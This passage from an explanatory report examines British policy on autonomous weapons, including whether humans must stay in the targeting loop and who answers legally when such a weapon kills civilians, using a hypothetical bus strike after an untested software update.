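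Carns told the newspaper he always says "there must be a human in the loop". He added that one must have "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because Britain's adversaries would not care about keeping a human in the loop. He mentioned existing British missiles that fly forward, identify targets and strike them. The newspaper paraphrased him as saying that this would happen only in exceptional circumstances.

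Carns also insisted that his views were consistent with government policy, and he was probably right about the policy's wording. The 2022 policy does not require humans always to choose the targets, although the Financial Times presents the issue as whether to give up such a rule. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", and officials could decide that involvement before launch is appropriate. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, but that doing so could put significant pressure on the legal frameworks for responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. In 2021, however, the ministry gave an assurance that no British weapon would be capable of attacking targets without human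 control. Carns's remarks are consistent with that assurance only if limits set before launch count as human control.

The remarks did not announce a new policy, and Carns left the post on 11 June, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2026). Britain has since changed prime minister. After the CCW's Review Conference in November, the minister for defence readiness and industry, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that there must be provision for human involvement in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* relays this statement from a report by the UK Defence Journal, so the exact wording should not carry much weight. The statement also leaves open whether human involvement may end at launch.

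Much depends on what "when required" means. It could cover missile defence, where there is no time for approval, or a weapon whose link an enemy has jammed. It could also cover an army that wants to strike more targets than its operators can approve. This last case is the most worrying, because the army would be removing the human check while increasing the number of strikes.

On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones struck an oil facility in Latvia, an accident that shows what can go wrong when the link fails. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times, one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly because jamming had confused them. If that theory is correct, a target profile could not have prevented the strike, since the Latvian facility presumably fitted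 it. A reliable limit on the area of attack could have, but jamming may disable the navigation that such a limit depends on.

Without approval or supervision, people have to contribute everything by the time the weapon is activated. For the heat-seeking weapon, the commander would need an error rate measured on vehicles like the ones on this road, and a recent count of those vehicles. The commander would also have to estimate how many civilians might be near a real tank, and judge that destroying the tank will still justify the harm to them at the end of the search. A person who approves each strike may notice that one of these assumptions is wrong. Without that approval, nobody corrects the mistake unless the designers built in an abort condition that covers it.

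The government is spending heavily on the early stages. War on the Rocks reports that the government's investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, and that an agreement signed in August 2026 lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine. Such data could well reduce wrong matches in places that resemble Ukraine. It would help less with a weapon used elsewhere, and it would not help a commander weigh the harm from a particular strike.

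Carns's argument about adversaries explains why an army might want a weapon that needs no approval, but an enemy's indifference does not give the commander the missing information. Britain's 2022 paper says that the parties to a conflict must follow IHL "in all circumstances", whatever means they use. Early control could plausibly be enough for a strike that nobody approves if the search is short and covers an empty desert that the commander surveyed just before launch, because little will probably change in that time. By the fifth hour of a search on a public road, nobody involved in the weapon's lifecycle knows who is beside the tank. The armed forces could shorten the search or have someone watch the weapon. If they can do neither, the commander should not send it.

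## Who answers for an unlawful attack

If a commander uses an autonomous weapon and it kills civilians, their families will want to know who is to blame. A chart of touchpoints doesn't settle this, because it shows who could influence the weapon, and people can influence an attack without having to answer for it. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish responsibility, which includes moral as well as legal duties, from accountability, which concerns legal liability and its consequences. Delegates in Geneva sometimes use the two words interchangeably. An engineer may have a responsibility to work carefully on a target profile even if no court could convict them for a later strike. Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2020), in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complain that people often use both words as broad ideas without making them workable.

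When many people contribute to a harmful result, each person's share may be too small or remote to justify blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Sometimes the only difficulty is that outsiders cannot find out who did what, and better records would help. But even a full investigation may find that several people's minor mistakes together killed someone, and that nobody did anything bad enough to deserve punishment.

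### The nearest operator

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

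One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators concluded from a misleading reading that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters and designers had left the operators without the information they needed. A presidential commission recognised these wider problems, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

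Elish chose well-known civilian accidents and relied partly on press coverage, so her cases show how operators can end up being blamed, but not how often this happens or how a military court would treat them. Boulanin and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that commanders might hide their own misconduct by blaming a supposed technical failure.

Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, told the House of Lords in written evidence that holding someone to account must also be fair. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, he uses the term "predesignated scapegoat" for a person who could neither understand what the AI was doing nor intervene. Blaming that person would also leave the real cause of the harm uncorrected.

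### The British answer

In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United Kingdom held as a principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States answer for internationally wrongful acts, and individuals for crimes under international and domestic law. It denied that its lifecycle approach shifts command accountability to developers, but said the specification they receive must ensure that the user can rely on the weapon "in a way that supports accountability".

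Once the armed forces deploy the weapon, accountability lies with its trained operators and with commanders at every level, who decide with specialist advice. Military orders, directives and standard procedures set out the chain of command. Training must teach everyone involved in a decision to use the weapon how to use it, what effect to expect, and that they remain accountable for that effect.

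A clear advantage of this answer is that a commander cannot escape scrutiny by listing all the engineers and testers who worked on the weapon. It also resembles a bargain in which the commander accepts accountability and the ministry supplies a weapon the commander can trust. Britain did not explain what happens if the ministry does not supply such a weapon. A commander who reasonably relied on a faulty weapon has a good defence, and the submission does not identify anyone who would answer instead. Developers may still be accountable for their own work, since Britain denied only that they take over the commander's accountability.

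Perhaps Britain meant "accountable" in the weaker sense of having to explain oneself. A commander can owe an explanation for every strike without being guilty of anything. But accountability in that sense would not determine who will be punished or pay compensation. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin observe in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy debate has paid little attention to how anyone would hold people responsible in practice.

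### A bus and a software update

A hypothetical case illustrates a difficulty with the British answer. In March, military lawyers approve the heat-seeking weapon after trials in which it ignored every bus. In June, the enemy begins covering tank engines with insulating mats, so an engineer at the manufacturer changes the target profile to accept cooler engines. A project officer at the ministry classes the change as immaterial. Nobody repeats the trials with buses or sends the new version to the lawyers, and the release note lists only better detection of covered tanks.

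In July a commander plans a one-hour search of a quiet road, advised by a lawyer who has read the March review. An operator supervises the weapon and can veto a strike. The screen shows a symbol marked "armoured vehicle", and 20 seconds later the weapon destroys a bus, killing eleven people.

The strike was a terrible mistake, but it may not have been unlawful. Speaking of attacks in general, Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that one that causes excessive civilian harm can still be lawful if the commander weighed the expected harm in good faith, used the information available, and decided as a reasonable commander would have.

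According to Boulanin and colleagues, prosecutors of a war crime must prove a serious violation of IHL, the prohibited conduct, the accused person's state of mind, and a recognised form of participation, such as ordering the crime or assisting it. The state of mind is the main obstacle. Someone acts with intent if they mean to hit civilians, and with knowledge if they are aware that this will happen in the ordinary course of events. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it without good reason, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. Additional Protocol I requires the accused to have acted "wilfully", and states disagree about whether that includes recklessness or negligence.

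**The commander** had good reason to believe that the weapon ignored buses, and so had neither intent nor knowledge. The commander might have been reckless if they had noticed the new version number, learned that nobody had tested it with buses, and launched the weapon anyway. Not asking about the version at all looks more like negligence. It might also breach the duty to take precautions, but Boulanin and colleagues find no clear basis in IHL treaties for treating such a breach as a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, such a breach can form part of the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. A state that has not put that crime into its own law may be unable to prosecute.

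This limitation matters well beyond the invented case. Boulanin and colleagues expect most unlawful harm from autonomous weapons to come from poor precautions, because few users will deliberately program a weapon to attack civilians.

Commanders can be liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and did not prevent it. This liability does not apply if the subordinate committed no crime.

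**The operator** had 20 seconds and a misleading label. If the operator had seen the bus on another camera and let the strike continue, a prosecutor could argue that the operator knew what would happen. Otherwise there is little basis for a criminal charge. But the operator was the last person who could have stopped the strike, so an investigator who looked only at those 20 seconds might blame the operator. Elish describes this kind of misplaced blame.

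**The reviewers** approved the March version and never saw the June one. Taniel Yusef, a researcher at Cambridge who also worked with the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) in June of that year that a weapon is no longer the one that was reviewed after enough changes in the field. She asked at what point anyone is still accountable for "the same weapon".

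In the bus case, the commander's legal adviser assumed that the March review still applied, while the reviewers assumed that any important change would come back to them. Boulanin and colleagues warn that reviewers and advisers may each leave a risk for the other to identify, and suggest guidelines for dividing the work between them. The project officer made the more serious mistake by classing the update as immaterial. If the officer did not think about buses, this was probably negligence, which would be much less serious than ignoring a tester's warning and may be better handled by military discipline than by a war crimes trial.

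**The developer** is also hard to prosecute. Boulanin and colleagues identify two main barriers: developers often work outside the period of an armed conflict, and they rarely intend a crime. The first barrier is weaker here because the engineer changed the software during the war. The second remains because the engineer meant the change to help find tanks.

Some experts would treat developers as assisting a war crime. But the relevant provision of the Rome Statute covers someone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. And if neither the commander nor the operator committed a crime, the engineer had none to assist. The engineer's position would change if their own tests had shown the new version attacking buses and they had hidden the results. Boulanin and colleagues think that states may need new rules designed for developers if they want to hold them criminally responsible.

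### When the state answers

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is found guilty. It is responsible for any breach of IHL that it commits through its agents, including a failure to do something the law requires. A court could therefore consider the project officer's decision, the missing trials and the poor release note together, even if none would justify a prosecution.

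Boulanin and colleagues explain that a state is presumptively responsible for harm that one or more of its agents could reasonably have foreseen, whether they ignored the risk or never noticed it. A true accident does not necessarily make the state responsible. The harm in the bus case looks foreseeable, because a weapon that accepts cooler engines as targets may well accept more civilian vehicles. A short trial could have tested this. Britain might also have breached its separate duty to review new weapons if the update changed the weapon enough to require another review.

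Britain could try to plead *force majeure*, the defence that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply with the law. The defence fails if the state contributed to the situation or accepted the risk that it would arise, and here the ministry put an untested version into service.

Britain would have a better argument about timing. Some of the experts consulted by Boulanin and colleagues thought the duty to take precautions extends back to design and procurement, while others thought it applies only to military operations. On the narrower view, Britain could argue that the commander took every feasible precaution in July and that the mistakes in June did not breach this duty. Other experts would avoid the problem with strict liability, which would make a state answer for the harm without proof of fault. Boulanin and colleagues think this might encourage states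 to use the weapons only in restricted and controlled places.

The state is therefore the most promising defendant in the bus case, although Britain's 2024 statement on accountability after deployment focuses on operators and commanders. A successful claim against the state might lead to compensation and better testing, but it would not send anyone to prison.

### The evidence given to the Lords

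Noam Lubell, a professor of law at Essex, told the committee in March 2023 that people had made accountability seem more complicated than it is. He said armed forces should investigate, as they should after any suspected violation. A commander who deliberately harmed civilians or knowingly broke the operating instructions would be accountable. If the cause was a loose wire or a software fault, investigators would look for it in the design. If they could not explain the failure, the armed forces should withdraw the weapon, and anyone who kept using it knowing that it malfunctioned would be accountable. State responsibility would apply throughout. Daragh Murray, of Queen Mary University of London, similarly proposed checking whether each component was designed to be fit for its task and used for that task.

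Their method would work fairly well after the bus strike. Investigators could find the update, and a commander who used the same version the following week would be in a much worse legal position. It would help the families of the first eleven victims less, because the investigation might show only that several people had been careless.

Hinds was less confident that existing criminal law would be enough. Most legal systems require intent, and a weapon that keeps learning may produce a result nobody intended without malfunctioning. She called this "a fundamental break" with individual criminal responsibility. An enemy might also have deceived the weapon's sensors, and programmers often see only a small part of the code. Lubell and Murray were discussing narrow systems that work within limits set by people, so they and Hinds disagree partly about which weapons armed forces will use.

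Hinds also mentioned a proposal to treat certain people as responsible when investigators cannot trace the result to anyone's intention. She left open whether this would be fair or whether military users would accept it. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, also argues for a mechanism to impute accountability. Such a rule would ensure that someone answers, but if it named the operator, it would create a moral crumple zone by law. It would be fairer to name an official with the power to order more tests or withdraw the weapon, and to tell that person in advance.

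The draft articles that Britain supports require commanders to anticipate the damage from an attack even though they do not choose its exact target, time or place. In the June session, Laura Nolan, a software engineer who had left Google over its military work, called this "an impossible task". Her objection is strongest when a weapon spends a long time searching busy roads. Lord Houghton, a former Chief of the Defence Staff and a member of the committee, suggested that legal responsibility would remain with the level of command that authorised the autonomy. Investigators would then know where to start, but not whether the commander had the information needed to carry that responsibility.

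### A mock inquiry into a death in Egypt

In *It Takes a Village*, Jayanti and Avin (2024) describe a project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk that set out to test Britain's claim that its existing arrangements are sufficient. They first presented the work at a workshop in 2020, and *An Anthology of Global Risk* later reprinted it. They adapted a published war-gaming scenario from RAND, an American research organisation, so that a British autonomous weapon kills a civilian during an extraction mission in Egypt. They tried out the scenario in a role-play with experts in Cambridge, then used the final version for a mock parliamentary inquiry.

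Jayanti and Avin interviewed 18 experts, for between 45 minutes and two hours each, in fields including British military strategy, procurement, weapons development, law, military ethics and robotics. They asked the experts who should bear responsibility for the death, what information they would need to decide, and whether the weapon's autonomy created any gaps. The table summarises the decisions they identified at each stage and the groups they considered most relevant.

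| Stage | Decisions that may matter in an inquiry | Main groups |
|---|---|---|
| Military need | Whether the need justifies the weapon, and which technology to pursue | Ministry, procurement agency, contractors |
| Technical design | Whether to build for general use or one specific task; how to document known failures | Contractors, government scientists and analysts |
| Human–computer interaction | What to show the operator, send to distant command centres and keep in logs | Contractors, government scientists and analysts, operators |
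| Testing | Which conditions and surprises to test, and how often | Contractors, procurement agency, operators |
| Procurement | How to balance cost, performance and risk; how to conduct the weapon review | Procurement agency, reviewers, contractors |
| Deployment | What to tell commanders about the weapon's record and the new situation | Commanders, operators |
| Engagement | How to keep operators aware of the context and hand over control between them | Operators |
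| Feedback | How to report faults and improve the process | Operators, commanders, procurement agency, contractors |

Jayanti and Avin concluded that assessing accountability "is in the details". They also concluded that the debate about meaningful human control focuses too narrowly on the final targeting decision, much as Ekelhof had argued. They worried that geopolitical pressure and financial incentives could erode standards. They recommended reporting, transparent procedures, and training in IHL, ethics and schemes of responsibility for everyone who works on these weapons.

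The study does not settle whether existing British governance is sufficient. Jayanti and Avin presented preliminary findings from one scenario, did not report how many experts held each view, and noted that some answers contradicted others. They did not conclude who should answer for the death in Egypt. Their table of stages is useful for identifying people an inquiry should question, but being involved at a stage does not make someone legally accountable.

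Contractors appear at six of the eight stages, but only operators appear at the moment of engagement. An inquiry limited to that moment would miss most of the people who shaped the attack. Jayanti and Avin call for "shared responsibility", but that could make the problem of many hands worse unless each person knows which decisions are theirs. In the bus case, the engineer, the project officer and the reviewers could all have shared responsibility for the update while each expected someone else to ask for a trial with buses.

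### Records that connect the stages

Boulanin and colleagues suggest an electronic paper trail for decisions and a "black box" on the weapon that records its sensor data, communications and decisions. In the bus case, investigators would need to connect the record of the strike itself with several earlier ones:

- the software version that each trial and legal review covered;
- the engineer's reasons for the update and any known side effects;
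- the name of the official who classed it as immaterial, with the reasons and any objections;
- what the commander, operator and legal adviser learned about the change, and when.

Every entry should carry the version number so that an investigator could trace the destruction of the bus back to the decision in June. If the record began only with the launch, the operator's failure to veto the strike would look much more important than it was.

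Even a complete log can be wrong about who was killed. Yusef warned the Lords committee that a weapon might report a military target because its calculation produced that label, when the people it killed were civilians. Investigators therefore need the original sensor data and reports from the ground as well as the weapon's own classification.

Hinds noted that Britain's 2022 policy promises to establish clearly who has authority, and therefore who is accountable and responsible, whenever British forces deploy weapons that use AI. The ministry's 2024 rules require teams to set out who is accountable in each agreed context of use and to test updates. The lawyers who review the weapons list their evidence. These duties should leave a record of much of the work before deployment, but they do not by themselves ensure that someone connects a later update to the information a commander received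 before a particular attack.

In the 2024 submission, Britain asked only for "suitable feedback and reporting mechanisms". It did not call for a black box or specify what the records must contain, how long to keep them or who may examine them. The Geneva talks have not produced a shared requirement either, since the final text of September 2026 dropped its reference to traceability. Britain could require such records without waiting for a treaty. They would show who made each mistake that led to the bus strike, although carelessness would still not be a war crime.
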